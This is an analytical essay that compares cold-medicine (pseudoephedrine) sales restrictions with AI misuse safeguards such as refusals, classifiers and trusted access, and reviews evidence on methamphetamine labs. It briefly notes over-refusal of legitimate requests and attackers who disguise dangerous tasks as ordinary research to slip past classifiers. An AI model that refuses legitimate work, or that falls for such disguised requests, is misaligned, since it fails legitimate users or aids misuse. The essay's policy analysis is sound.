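# What Cold-Medicine Restrictions Show About Weighing User Burden Against Misuse in AI

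## What do cold-medicine rules and AI restrictions have in common?

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant used for colds and allergies. Illegal drug producers can convert it into methamphetamine, a highly addictive stimulant, so the United States has restricted trade in it step by step since 1988. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now impose similar restrictions. Their newest models can help a biologist develop a medicine, but the same ability could help someone else develop a weapon, so the developers block or weaken part of what the models can do. Both policies burden people who mean no harm. The cold sufferer has to ask at a counter and show a driving licence, and the biologist may get a refusal or a poorer answer.

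Both kinds of rules deal with requests whose purpose cannot be seen directly. A pharmacist cannot know what a buyer will do with a box of tablets, and an AI model has little more than the words of the request to go on. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. A programmer who wants to repair them and an intruder who wants to exploit them can word the request the same way.

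Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, suggests imagining that 1,000 different people have sent the same message. The model typically cannot verify who is writing, so its reply works as a policy toward all of them. Anthropic concludes that some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one sender in a million could do harm with the result, while others are fine even if most senders mean ill, because the harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. A pharmacy rule is also a policy toward everyone, because lawmakers cannot write one that applies only to methamphetamine producers, who look like other customers.

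### Why producers wanted cold tablets

American shops have sold pseudoephedrine without a prescription since the Food and Drug Administration first allowed it in 1976, according to Pharmacy Times' *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 Takes Aim at Drug Crisis* (2022). *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements*, a case study from Western Australia, describes the drug as an effective decongestant. Its effectiveness matters for the comparison with AI because patients would have lost nothing from a restriction on a useless medicine.

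Methamphetamine producers wanted pseudoephedrine because they could not make it themselves. Pseudoephedrine and its close relative ephedrine, which some asthma products contain, are precursors, chemicals from which a drug is made. Manufacturing them takes so much capital and such exacting technique that only a handful of chemical companies in the world do it, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *Methamphetamine*. Illegal labs therefore depended on diversion, the movement of legally sold products into illegal production, and legislators saw a narrow point at which they could intervene. The drug's harms gave them reason to try. In 2005, methamphetamine use was associated with nearly 1,000 deaths in the United States, and more than 169,000 people sought treatment for addiction to it or to amphetamine, according to figures in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*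 (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013). The labs also caught fire and left toxic waste behind.

### Four federal acts and what each left out

Congress began by imposing record-keeping and reporting requirements on bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988, which exempted finished medicines. Traffickers noticed the exemption and turned to tablets whose only active ingredient was ephedrine, according to *U.S. Chemical Control*, a history of these laws from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

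The Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993 closed that gap and required distributors of the listed chemicals to register with the DEA. It left pseudoephedrine tablets unregulated, along with tablets that combined ephedrine with another active ingredient. The DEA reported in *Implementation of the Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993* (1995) that several wholesalers had switched to the unregulated combinations before the detailed regulations took effect. Some of those wholesalers may only have wanted to avoid paperwork, but traffickers also switched to the combinations, as well as to pseudoephedrine.

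Congress responded with the Comprehensive Methamphetamine Control Act of 1996, which extended the controls to medicines containing pseudoephedrine and to the ephedrine combinations. Shops had to keep records of sales above a set quantity, but this time tablets sold in blister packs were generally exempt. The Methamphetamine Anti-Proliferation Act of 2000 lowered the threshold for pseudoephedrine to 9 grams per transaction and kept the blister-pack exemption. As DEA's *Retail Sales of Scheduled Listed Chemical Products* (2006) explains, the threshold worked much like a sales limit because most shops did not want to keep records or register. In 2006 the DEA had two registered retail distributors in the whole country. But much of the product was sold in blister packs, so the threshold generally did not apply to it.

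Dobkin and colleagues conclude that each of these federal efforts led producers to switch to whatever source remained unregulated. Congress had exempted some products to spare ordinary buyers and shopkeepers, and producers bought those products next. Feder (2006), in *The Legal Regulation of Sales of Over-the-Counter Cold and Allergy Medication*, traces the lighter treatment of retail medicines to the idea that drug control should not unduly interfere with the public's access to them.

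### The states and the act of 2005

By 2004, when reports of methamphetamine labs peaked, cold tablets sold on open shelves had become a main source of supply for the labs, and states began restricting sales before Congress did. Oklahoma was first, with a 2004 law that confined most pseudoephedrine products to pharmacies but exempted liquid and gel combination products. Buyers had to show photo identification, sign a log and stay under 9 grams in any thirty days unless a doctor had prescribed more. Dobkin and colleagues count 35 states that passed such laws between 2004 and 2006, while Feder counts at least 39, including laws on other products containing the same chemicals. All 35 states in the first count capped sales and moved the products out of customers' reach, most required identification, and 24 required a logbook.

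The federal Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, signed in March 2006, then set minimum restrictions for the whole country, which states can tighten but not loosen. From April 2006, a shop could sell one person no more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine a day, and nobody could buy more than 9 grams in thirty days. From the end of September, shops also had to keep the product behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification, and record each sale, with the buyer's name, address and signature, in a logbook that they kept for two years. The act also exempts the sale of a single package with no more than 60 milligrams, or two ordinary tablets, from the logbook requirement.

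These limits are higher than they sound. DEA's *CMEA General Information* (2006) converts them to 146 tablets a day and 366 every thirty days, at 30 milligrams per tablet. A person who took two tablets four times a day for thirty days would use 240, so the limits should rarely stop a patient who is treating a single cold. The ordinary buyer notices the counter, the identity check and the signature. Capital News Service's *Have a Cold?* (2007) warned Maryland shoppers about this "red tape" a year after the federal rules arrived.

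### From the counter to the prescription

Laid out by how much they demand of the buyer, the restrictions form a rough ladder.

| Restriction | What the buyer meets | What it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Counter storage | Has to ask staff for the product | Theft from open shelves |
| Identification and logbook | Shows photo identification and signs | Anonymous repeat purchases |
| Purchase caps | Cannot exceed a daily or monthly quantity | Bulk buying by one person |
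| Electronic tracking | Loses the sale if a shared database shows the limit already reached | Buying the maximum at several shops |
| Prescription-only rule | Needs a prescription for any purchase | Buying without a prescriber's approval |

The upper two steps came later and reached fewer places. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 19 states had tracking systems that refuse a sale in real time as of December 2012. Seventeen of them shared one system, which the manufacturers of pseudoephedrine products paid for. Oregon, Mississippi, and 63 cities and counties in Missouri required a prescription.

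Even the mildest restriction, keeping the medicine behind the counter, met resistance. When the DEA first proposed this for ephedrine tablets in the 1990s, one commenter objected that it would create a third class of drugs, between prescription medicines and those sold openly. The agency replied that the requirement would control diversion without restricting the public's access. Opponents of the later state laws did not accept that reasoning. Feder reports their argument that a law-abiding person with a cold wants to buy medicine at the local convenience store, and some of the new rules stopped such stores from selling it.

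Finlay, Stoecker and Cunningham (2015) point out in *Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience* that legislators usually adopt several of these steps together. Dobkin and colleagues found the dates of the different state rules so highly correlated that they studied the arrival of the earliest one. Evidence on the lower three steps is therefore mostly about the combined effect of several rules, so a result may not be due to the logbook or the cap alone.

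Restrictions short of a prescription requirement work without anyone learning why the buyer wants the product. They use quantity as a proxy for purpose, on the theory that someone with a cold needs little and a producer needs a lot. Under a prescription-only rule, a health professional considers the reason, so the quantity limit can be dropped. GAO notes that there is no set limit on how much pseudoephedrine a prescriber may order. This check depends on the prescriber's attention, however, and GAO adds that patients may not have to see the prescriber in person.

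### The AI counterparts

AI developers have four main tools for limiting misuse. The simplest is refusal. Developers train models to decline clearly malicious requests, such as OpenAI's example of stealing login credentials. Over-refusal occurs when a safeguard treats a legitimate request as dangerous and the user gets no answer.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and flags those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one possible response to a flagged request, a fallback to a less capable model, so that the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. The decongestants that stayed on the open shelf are a similar fallback for pharmacy customers.

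Trusted access is a programme that gives vetted users capabilities that ordinary accounts lack. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company released a single model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards designed to permit work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, is available only through trusted access. Of the AI restrictions, trusted access is the most like a prescription, because someone checks who the user is.

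The classifier has no good counterpart at the pharmacy. Tracking databases and classifiers both block requests automatically, but a database does so by adding up grams and comparing the total with a fixed limit. A classifier has to estimate from the wording whether a request is dangerous, which allows kinds of error that adding up grams does not.

### False alarms and base rates

A classifier can flag a legitimate request (a false positive) or miss a dangerous one (a false negative). With a given classifier, a developer can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic openly made this tradeoff when it launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, expecting many false positives.

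How many legitimate users a classifier blocks for each misuser it stops depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are malicious. Suppose a model receives a million requests, each from a different person, and ten are malicious. Suppose too that the classifier catches nine of those ten and has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags one legitimate request in a hundred. It then blocks nine misusers and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one blocked request in 1,100 is malicious.

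In general, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches and *f* the false positive rate. The malicious share of all blocked requests is then

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, the term with *f* is much larger than the other one, so catching the tenth misuser barely changes the result. Lowering the false positive rate *f* helps, but it would have to fall from one in a hundred to about one in 110,000 for half of the blocked requests in the example to be malicious.

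Whether the block is a mistake depends on how much harm it prevents. It isn't worth ten thousand lost answers if the nine misusers could have found what they wanted in a library, but it may be well worth them if one of the nine would have caused an epidemic. Anthropic defended the block on Fable 5 with roughly this second argument.

Sales limits put a small burden on every buyer. Everyone must show identification and sign, whatever the purpose, but a cap of 366 tablets a month should turn away few people with colds. A classifier does not affect most users but keeps a minority from getting a full answer. That minority may not be random, since biologists ask about viruses far more often than novelists do. An average over all users can hide the burden on such a group.

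Anyone who knows the rule can exploit its false negatives. Anthropic writes that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The pharmacy equivalent is smurfing, in which a producer recruits many people to buy the legal maximum each, so that every purchase passes the check, and then pools the medicine.

### Three quantities to compare

Judging either kind of restriction requires knowing three quantities. The first is the misuse stopped, meaning harm that the rule prevents from happening anywhere. The second is the misuse moved elsewhere, where people do the same harm by a different route, such as another form of tablet (as happened after the early federal acts), a lab in another country, or a different developer's AI model. The first two are easy to confuse because a count of seized labs or blocked requests covers only the place where the rule applies, so the count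 is the same whether a producer quits or finds another supplier.

The remaining quantity is the value lost by legitimate users, whether through an extra trip to a pharmacy or an abandoned research question. Authorities are least likely to have records of this loss, because police report the labs they find but shoppers don't report going home without a decongestant. When GAO reviewed the prescription-only rules, it could not determine their overall effect on consumers' welfare because basic data, such as the cost of obtaining a prescription, did not exist.

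## Did the rules reduce the number of methamphetamine labs?

Reports of methamphetamine labs fell steeply after the sales limits arrived, but within a few years they were rising again. Police across the United States reported 24,155 lab incidents in 2004, 6,951 in 2007, 15,314 in 2010 and 13,530 in 2011, the last year for which GAO's report gives a national total, according to DEA records that GAO compiled. *2014 Follow-up Report* (Mattson, 2014), a brief for Tennessee's legislature, puts the state's 2012 count at 1,717, or 13% of the national total, which implies about 13,000 incidents nationwide.

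Officials credited the fall mainly to the sales limits, which made pseudoephedrine harder to get. They attributed the later rise to smurfing and to a simpler production method, which spread from 2007 and let users make small amounts for themselves with less pseudoephedrine. Because each batch yielded less, a given number of incidents probably represented less of the drug in 2010 than in 2004. Counts climbed in the South and the Midwest but stayed low in the West and the Northeast, which complicates any comparison between states with different rules.

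### How good is the count?

Nobody has a full count of illegal labs. The DEA's database contains only the incidents that police agencies report, and they must report one only when the DEA pays for the cleanup. By February 2011, the DEA had spent its $8.3 million in cleanup money for the fiscal year, and the cleanup programme did not restart until October. GAO therefore thinks the 2011 total is probably too low.

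Tennessee's monthly records suggest that federal cleanup money strongly affected how many incidents police recorded. They recorded 680 from March to June 2010, but only 325 in the same months of 2011, when they had no federal cleanup money. In July 2011 the count rose back to 169, slightly above the 156 recorded in July 2010. Mattson reports that narcotics officials in Tennessee and other states attributed the drop to police looking less actively for labs while nobody was paying for the cleanup.

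Those monthly figures come from Tennessee's own system and differ from the DEA's. From 2010 to 2011, the DEA's count for the state rose from 2,153 to 2,326, while the state's own count fell from 2,082 to 1,687. A one-year change in one state deserves little weight.

The DEA also revises its records of earlier years. During 2012 its intelligence centre added more than 30,000 incidents from another database, some dating back to 1998. Researchers who obtained the data before that revision therefore had different numbers from those who obtained it afterwards, which matters for the dispute over Oregon.

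### What the first state laws achieved

The national decline in labs does not by itself show that the laws worked. California's count fell from 1,764 in 2002 to 855 in 2004, when few states had restricted sales, and Dobkin and colleagues date the start of the national decline to before the states' restrictions took effect. To separate the laws' effect from other causes of the decline, they used the fact that states acted at different times between 2004 and 2006.

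Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in states that have just adopted a law with the change over the same months in states that have not. Suppose police in the states with the new law go from finding 20 labs a month to finding 10, while police in the other states go from 20 to 15. The estimated effect of the law is a reduction of five labs a month, the difference between the two declines. This estimate assumes that, without the law, the number of labs found would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

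In its simplest form, the model is

labs found = *β* × law in force + state effect + month effect + error.

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Missouri having far more labs than Vermont. The month effect accounts for anything that changed everywhere at once. With both accounted for, *β* is the average change in a state's monthly count once its first restriction took effect. The main result comes from a version that also gives each state its own straight-line trend. Other versions allow curved trends and control for unemployment, food-stamp use and the weather. The data cover all fifty states and the District of Columbia from January 2002 to March 2008.

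Dobkin and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced the number of labs by about five per state per month, a 36% reduction from an average of 13.9. The estimated decline was 32% for labs that could make less than two ounces at a time, 54% for those that could make two to eight ounces, and 22% for larger labs, though the last estimate was not statistically significant. Lab counts in adopting states did not fall unusually in the twelve months before the laws, which supports the assumption that these states would otherwise have followed the same path as the others. The counts showed no sign of recovery in the first year after the laws.

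Losing a small lab reduces supply less than losing a large one, so the researchers also estimated productive capacity. They sorted labs into six size classes and multiplied the reduction in each class by a typical capacity. By this estimate, the amount domestic labs could produce fell by about 25%. The estimate ranged only from 23% to 28% when they used lower or higher capacities within each class, but it dropped to 17% when they treated the uncertain reductions among large labs as zero.

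The national count fell by 71% between 2004 and 2007, roughly twice the 36% effect found by comparing states. That comparison therefore doesn't support crediting the laws with the whole national drop.

These estimates still depend on how many labs police found, which is the number operating multiplied by the chance of detection. If a law halves the number of labs but raises the chance of detection by 10%, the number found drops by only 45%. Detection may have risen, since some police departments visited the homes of people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks. In that case, the true reduction was larger than 36%. If police searched less once the problem seemed to be shrinking, the true reduction was smaller.

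Several national chains announced that they would restrict sales in all their stores around August 2005, including stores in states that had no law yet. This would make states with and without laws more alike and hide part of the laws' effect. Dobkin and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the 22 states that had acted before that date, and again found a large reduction in labs.

### No visible change beyond the labs

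The same study looked for effects on the drug's price, its use and arrests. It found none that held up.

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Estimates between $1.83 lower and $2.89 higher per gram, from an average of $49; none significant | Undercover police purchases are not a random sample of sales |
| Purity | Up 7% to 10%, with weak statistical support | Same source as price, with large swings before the laws |
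| Workplace drug tests | Practically no change | The data end in April 2006 and cover only workers whose employers test |
| Hospital drug tests | No significant change | Doctors choose whom to test, and the estimates are less precise |
| Arrests for possession and sale | No clear change | The police category includes other drugs, and monthly figures are volatile |

The workplace result is the most precise of these and rules out a rise or fall of more than about a tenth in the share of workers who tested positive. Across states, both kinds of drug test also correlate closely with the national drug survey (0.89 for workplace tests and 0.85 for hospital tests), so they are reasonable stand-ins for drug use in the wider population.

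But a urine test is better at detecting that someone has stopped using methamphetamine than that they have cut down. It usually detects the drug for three to five days after use, and halving the dose would shorten that period by only nine to twelve hours. Heavy users could therefore have cut their intake considerably without changing the share of positive tests. The steady price is some evidence against a large reduction, since a serious shortage should have raised it.

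The study's data also end in March 2008, when the rebound had barely begun. The 36% figure therefore covers only the first years of the sales limits, before smurfing and small-scale production had spread.

### Electronic tracking did not stop the rebound

States responded to the rebound in two ways. Most states that acted chose electronic tracking, which enforces the existing purchase caps across all participating shops. GAO examined lab incidents in the three states that had used tracking longest.

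| State | Tracking began | 2004 | 2007 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky | June 2008 | 622 | 310 | 743 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
| Oklahoma | 2006 | 914 | 114 | 784 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee | 2006 | 2,369 | 603 | 1,494 | 2,153 | 2,326 |

In Oklahoma and Tennessee, tracking was in force throughout the rise after 2007. Kentucky ended the period with almost three times as many incidents as in 2004, when the national count peaked. Incidents then fell in all three states in 2012, to 12% to 25% below their 2010 levels according to Mattson, but each state still reported more than 700.

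In 2011 the system that manufacturers paid for blocked about 435,000 attempted purchases in 11 states, close to 3% of all attempts. These refusals had no obvious relation to the number of labs. In 2012 the system blocked 2% to 3% of the pseudoephedrine that people tried to buy in each of Tennessee, Michigan and Illinois. But between 2010 and 2012 lab incidents fell by 20% in Tennessee and 31% in Michigan, and rose by 72% in Illinois.

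Tracking may still have had some effect. Incidents also rose by 85% in Ohio, which had no statewide tracking, so the states that adopted it might have fared worse without it. Tracking may also have raised the recorded count by leading police to labs. The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents the medicine's manufacturers, attributes Tennessee's high numbers partly to vigilant police and good data systems. The association has an interest in that explanation, because tracking is the alternative to a prescription-only rule that would cut its members' sales, but detection does affect the count. Even so, the figures show that tracking failed to keep the number of labs low.

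### The dispute over Oregon

Oregon adopted a stricter rule in July 2006, requiring a prescription for the restricted cold medicines. Its reported lab incidents fell from 632 in 2004 to 11 in 2011. Supporters of prescription-only rules cited this as a success, but Oregon's neighbours, which had no such rule, also lost most of their labs.

| State | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2011 | Fall from 2005 to 2011 |
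|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | 632 | 232 | 67 | 43 | 11 | 95% |
| Washington | 962 | 547 | 337 | 240 | 33 | 94% |
| Nevada | 153 | 86 | 44 | 24 | 16 | 81% |
| Idaho | 75 | 35 | 23 | 23 | 8 | 77% |
| California | 855 | 510 | 444 | 307 | 122 | 76% |

GAO used a statistical model to compare Oregon's yearly rate of lab incidents per 100,000 residents with the rates in other states from 2002 to 2010. It counted the years through 2006 as before the prescription-only rule and the later years as after it. The model adjusted for factors including region, distance from Mexico, the makeup of the population, police numbers and drug arrests. GAO concluded that the rule was associated with a fall of more than 90% in Oregon's incident rate.

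Two other studies found no such effect. In *Changing over-the-counter ephedrine and pseudoephedrine products to prescription only*, Cunningham, Callaghan and colleagues (2012) used monthly counts of lab seizures from 2000 to early 2011. They modeled each state's ordinary month-to-month pattern, then tested whether the level shifted when a new rule began. In Oregon and nearby states, seizures had largely reached their lowest level months before the rule and changed little afterwards. The researchers call this a floor effect, meaning that Oregon had too few labs left for any rule to remove many.

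The economists Chris Stomberg and Arun Sharma reached a similar conclusion in a study for the Cascade Policy Institute, an Oregon think tank. Reason's *How About Fighting Meth Use by Not Requiring a Prescription for Pseudoephedrine?* reports their findings that most of the decline came before the prescription requirement, that Washington's count also fell by 90% between 2004 and 2010, and that by 2010 Oregon, Washington and California had similar rates per million residents. The manufacturers' association funded the study, and the conclusion suited its interests. But the main points are easy to check against the public counts, and they agree with those of Cunningham and colleagues.

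Much of the disagreement comes from which years each study counts as before the rule. GAO includes 2002 to 2004, when Oregon had around 600 incidents a year. The yearly counts average 426 before the rule and 32 after it, a drop of 92%. But most of that drop had happened by 2005, when Oregon moved the medicine behind the counter and police reported 232 incidents. The count fell to 67 in 2006, when the rule was in force for half the year. From then on, the rule could have prevented at most a few dozen incidents a year, unless the count would otherwise have risen again.

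Any estimate of whether Oregon's lab count would have risen without its rule depends on the choice of comparison states. GAO drew its comparison group from across the country, including states where labs came back after 2007. Oregon's count looks impressively low beside those states but ordinary beside its western neighbours, whose counts also stayed low. The same averaging gives a fall of 86% in both Washington and Nevada. A comparison with Washington alone would credit Oregon's rule with a reduction of a little under half. GAO's model allowed only for fixed regional differences, which cannot capture a decline confined to the West. GAO also left California out of the comparison group, partly because of data gaps and early policies that affected a dozen or so states.

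GAO measured the change in logarithms, so a fall from 40 incidents to 20 counts the same as one from 600 to 300. When counts are this low, a very large percentage change can amount to a small number of labs. GAO also used different data, obtained after the DEA's revision. It had 632 incidents for Oregon in 2004 and 21 in 2010, while Stomberg and Sharma had 467 and 12.

GAO was aware of some of these problems. It warned that the 90% figure should be read in light of a rate that was already low and falling. It also ran a second analysis comparing Oregon with a weighted mix of other states, but used it only to confirm the direction of the effect because the mix matched Oregon poorly before the rule. When GAO applied the same method to Washington, Idaho and Nevada as if they had adopted the rule, it did not find reductions like Oregon's. This is the best evidence for GAO's conclusion, and it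 makes some effect plausible, but it does not show that the effect was as large as GAO estimated.

### Stronger evidence from Mississippi

Mississippi is a better test because it still had many labs when it adopted its rule in July 2010. *Pseudoephedrine Prescription Laws in Oregon and Mississippi* (2015), a review by Carnevale Associates for an organisation that drafts model drug laws, reports that incidents in Mississippi fell from 960 in 2009 to 321 in 2011, 250 in 2012 and 2 in 2014.

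Cunningham and colleagues, whose monthly analysis found no effect in Oregon, did find one here. They estimate that the rule reduced lab seizures by about 29 a month, or 50%, and they saw no comparable decline in nearby states. Their data stop in early 2011, so the lapse in cleanup money can't have affected this result much.

Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2015), a team led by a different Cunningham, followed Mississippi for longer in *Is Mississippi's prescription-only precursor control law a prescription to decrease the production*. They used the synthetic control method, which builds an artificial comparison state from a weighted average of real ones. A computer chooses the weights so that the artificial state resembles the real one before the rule. Mississippi's comparison state was mainly a mix of Tennessee, the District of Columbia, Missouri and Kentucky. The study counted only labs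 with a capacity below two ounces, the kind most likely to depend on shop-bought medicine.

After the rule, police seized 766 such labs in Mississippi, compared with 3,403 in the artificial Mississippi, a reduction of 2,637 labs, or 77%. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other states as if it had adopted the rule. None showed as large an effect as Mississippi. Like Dobkin and colleagues, they found no change in the price of methamphetamine.

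The 77% figure may be too high. If Mississippi's police reported fewer of the labs they found in 2011, the year of the funding lapse, part of the measured difference would come from missing reports rather than fewer labs. The DEA's figures for Kentucky, Missouri and Tennessee, which had some of the country's highest lab counts, all rose that year. Missouri ran its own cleanup programme, so its police had less reason to stop reporting. The researchers also note that police may have searched less after the rule took effect.

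Carnevale Associates go much further and call the link between the prescription-only rules and the decline in labs "spurious" in both states. They point out that between 2009 and 2011 lab incidents also fell by 54% in Arkansas, 56% in Alabama and 57% in Louisiana, though they rose in Tennessee, Mississippi's other neighbor. These declines are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three counts were still rising in 2010 and the whole fall came in 2011, when federal cleanup money was unavailable for most of the year.

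The missing money cannot fully explain the declines, because the three counts stayed low in 2012. But two of the states had tightened their rules by then. In 2011 Arkansas began to require a prescription from most buyers without Arkansas identification and told pharmacists to judge whether each customer had a medical need. Some large retailers, including Walmart, then stopped selling the medicine there without a prescription. In 2012 Alabama began to require prescriptions from residents of prescription-only states. Because these two neighbours had partly adopted Mississippi's policy, their declines do not show that labs would have disappeared from Mississippi without it.

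The continued supply of methamphetamine in both states, which Carnevale Associates also cite, is not a reason to doubt the rules' effect on labs, because labs could close while the drug kept arriving from elsewhere. Their review included no statistical tests, whereas two separate studies with different methods found a substantial effect in Mississippi. A reduction of between half and three-quarters seems likely.

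### A patchwork in Missouri

In Missouri, individual local governments adopted the prescription-only rule. GAO found that between 2010 and 2011, lab incidents fell by nearly half in the southeast of the state, where most communities had adopted the rule, but rose statewide by almost 7%. The results are less clear over a slightly longer period. By July 2013, 70 local governments in 26 counties had adopted the rule. According to Mattson, incidents fell between 2010 and 2012 in 16 of these counties and rose or stayed about the same in the other ten.

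The rules may work better when they cover a wider area. A former president of the Missouri Narcotics Officers' Association saw the largest effect in the southeast, where many adjoining communities had the rule and the bordering states restricted sales to Missourians. The effect was weaker in counties near St. Louis, where producers could still buy the medicine without a prescription. Nobody had rigorously studied these local rules by the time of Mattson's brief, so the counts are only suggestive.

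### Why governments gave up the stricter rules

Oregon and Mississippi both ended their prescription-only rules on January 1, 2022, but neither did so because legislators had decided that the rules had failed to reduce the number of labs. Representative Bill Post, who sponsored Oregon's bill, said that the old law "worked" and that labs had gone down to almost nothing, according to Bend Bulletin's *Prescription would no longer be needed for pseudoephedrine* (2021), which reported the state House's 54 to 4 vote for the bill. Post argued that people should not have to see a doctor for a common cold medicine when no other state required it, according to KOIN, a Portland television station.

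Mississippi's legislature had already voted for repeal by then, 42 to 4 in the Senate and 117 to 3 in the House (Corder, 2021, *MS Legislature loosens access to pseudoephedrine*). Associated Press' *Mississippi law erases prescription for some decongestants* reports complaints that the remaining nonprescription decongestants were too weak. State Senator Joey Fillingane also said that drug agents were seeing more methamphetamine smuggled in from abroad. If the drug came from elsewhere, a rule against local production had less benefit to justify the trouble it caused patients.

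Not everyone accepted this. The Commercial Dispatch's *Some citizens, pharmacists have reservations about over-the-counter pseudoephedrine* (2022) quotes a former Mississippi narcotics agent, who said the law was meant to solve the lab problem, not the methamphetamine problem, and had done so. The Washington Examiner's *Oregon bill would legalize over the counter ephedrine* quotes an opponent of repeal in Oregon, who warned of "a resurgence of local toxic meth labs".

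Oregon and Mississippi both kept the medicine behind the counter. Oregon's *HB 2648* requires pharmacy staff to record each sale in an electronic system and limits how much each person can buy. Mississippi allows 3.6 grams a day and 7.2 grams in thirty days, and its thirty-day limit is lower than the federal one. Both states adopted the kind of rule that had failed to keep lab numbers down in Kentucky, Oklahoma and Tennessee a decade earlier.

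New Zealand took a similar step in 2011, making pseudoephedrine a prescription medicine to stop domestic methamphetamine production, according to Newshub's *Pharmacist concerned about safety as pseudoephedrine back on shelves after 2011 ban* (2024). 1News' *Pseudoephedrine back on shelves* (2024) cites a 2021 report that labs were increasing again while the rule was in force, using precursors from abroad. Imported methamphetamine was cheaper, but some buyers would pay more for the local product because they thought it was purer.

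The reversal fulfilled an ACT Party campaign promise. David Seymour, the associate health minister, argued that New Zealanders were going without decent cold medicine while gangs sold more methamphetamine than ever. The *Misuse of Drugs (Pseudoephedrine) Amendment Act 2024* (New Zealand Parliament, 2024) received assent on April 11, 2024, and pharmacies could sell medicines containing pseudoephedrine without a prescription from May 20. Chilton-Towle (2024) reported in *Pseudoephedrine is back* that burglars had broken into one pharmacy for the drug by July.

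It is unclear whether labs returned after these reversals. The state counts for Oregon and Mississippi in Carnevale Associates' review end in 2014, more than seven years before the repeals, and a burglary is weak evidence about production. A low count since 2022 would not prove that the old rules had been useless, because imports might by then have made home production unattractive even without a prescription requirement.

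### The harm that labs do

Fewer labs are a benefit even if people use as much methamphetamine as before, because making the drug injures people. The chemicals can explode or catch fire, and the newer small-scale method can be especially dangerous because the person making the drug often holds the container close to the body. GAO cites one hospital provider for which two burned patients cost more than $2 million each, and notes that many such patients have public insurance or none.

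The labs also harm children. Police reported that labs affected more than 21,000 children between 2002 and 2011, including children who had lived at or visited a site. In 2009, a 20-month-old boy in Kentucky died after drinking a corrosive liquid that adults in his home had left over from making the drug. From 2007 to 2011, Tennessee moved 1,625 children from homes with labs into foster care, at a cost of about $70 million.

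The labs also produce toxic waste, which producers often pour down drains or dump beside roads. The DEA estimates that each pound of methamphetamine leaves five to six pounds of waste. Removing the chemicals from an ordinary lab costs between $2,500 and $10,000, and the DEA has spent more than $142 million on this work since 2002. Property owners must separately pay to treat the contamination left in walls and carpets, which costs around $50,000 for an average site.

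These burdens shrank in the states with prescription-only rules. Mississippi's narcotics bureau counted 81% fewer endangered children in the first year of the state's rule. Mississippi's cleanup costs fell from over $1 million in 2010 to under $400,000 in 2011, though the lapse in federal funding may account for part of that saving. Oregon's cleanup costs fell from about $580,000 in 2005 to $43,000 in 2011, and a state official told GAO that Oregon had not removed a child from a home with an active lab since 2007. The prescription-only rule's contribution to these changes in Oregon is as uncertain as its effect on the number of labs.

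The savings are small compared with the total damage from methamphetamine. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker cite national estimates for 2005 of $29 million for cleanup and environmental damage and $32 million for injuries and deaths from lab accidents. Together, these made up about 0.3% of the estimated $23 billion cost of methamphetamine abuse. They leave out police time and foster care, and Tennessee's costs alone suggest that the full cost of labs was considerably higher. Still, most of the damage comes from people using the drug, wherever it was made.

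## Where did producers turn, and did less of the drug reach users?

Closing a lab protects the people around it, but it reduces drug use only if users cannot get the drug from someone else. Giommoni (2024) explains in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* that a producer who loses access to a chemical can quit, make the drug from other chemicals, or keep getting the same one through smuggling or theft. Producers who carry on usually make less at first, because setting up a new source takes time. Prices should rise and use should fall while the shortage lasts.

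### Pooled purchases and false names

The sales limits left pseudoephedrine in ordinary pharmacies, and many producers kept getting it there. GAO found that smurfing ranged from users who asked relatives and friends to buy for them to larger groups that recruited students, homeless people, the elderly and gang members. The larger groups sold to brokers, who often resold the medicine to Mexican trafficking organisations with big labs in California. A box that cost $7 or less could sell for $30 to $100, so producers who bought from smurfs paid at least four times the shop price. The number of labs rose again, so many producers evidently thought the price worth paying.

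Electronic tracking adds up purchases by ID, so a person with several IDs can buy several times the legal limit. In 2012, a traffic stop in Tennessee led police to a ring of at least eight people who had used more than 70 false IDs to buy over 664 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months. The tracking system blocked one purchase, of 2.4 grams. The ring bought about 9.5 grams per ID over the nine months, slightly more than the 9 grams federal law allows one person in thirty days. Eight people buying the federal maximum every month in their own names would have collected almost as much, 648 grams, so the false names may have helped the ring more by hiding its members than by raising its total.

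Blocking a sale can also deprive police of a lead. Indiana and Tennessee used to run systems that recorded excessive purchases without stopping them. Exceeding the limit was an offence, and police could use it to get a search warrant. Officials in both states told GAO that investigations became slower after they switched to a system that blocks sales, because those involved no longer stood out. False IDs also made the records less reliable, and some prosecutors came to prefer eyewitness accounts. The records could still be useful, as when a Tennessee task force set an alert on a known suspect and, after it went off, found that the suspect had sold the medicine to a producer in Mississippi.

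### Purchases in other states

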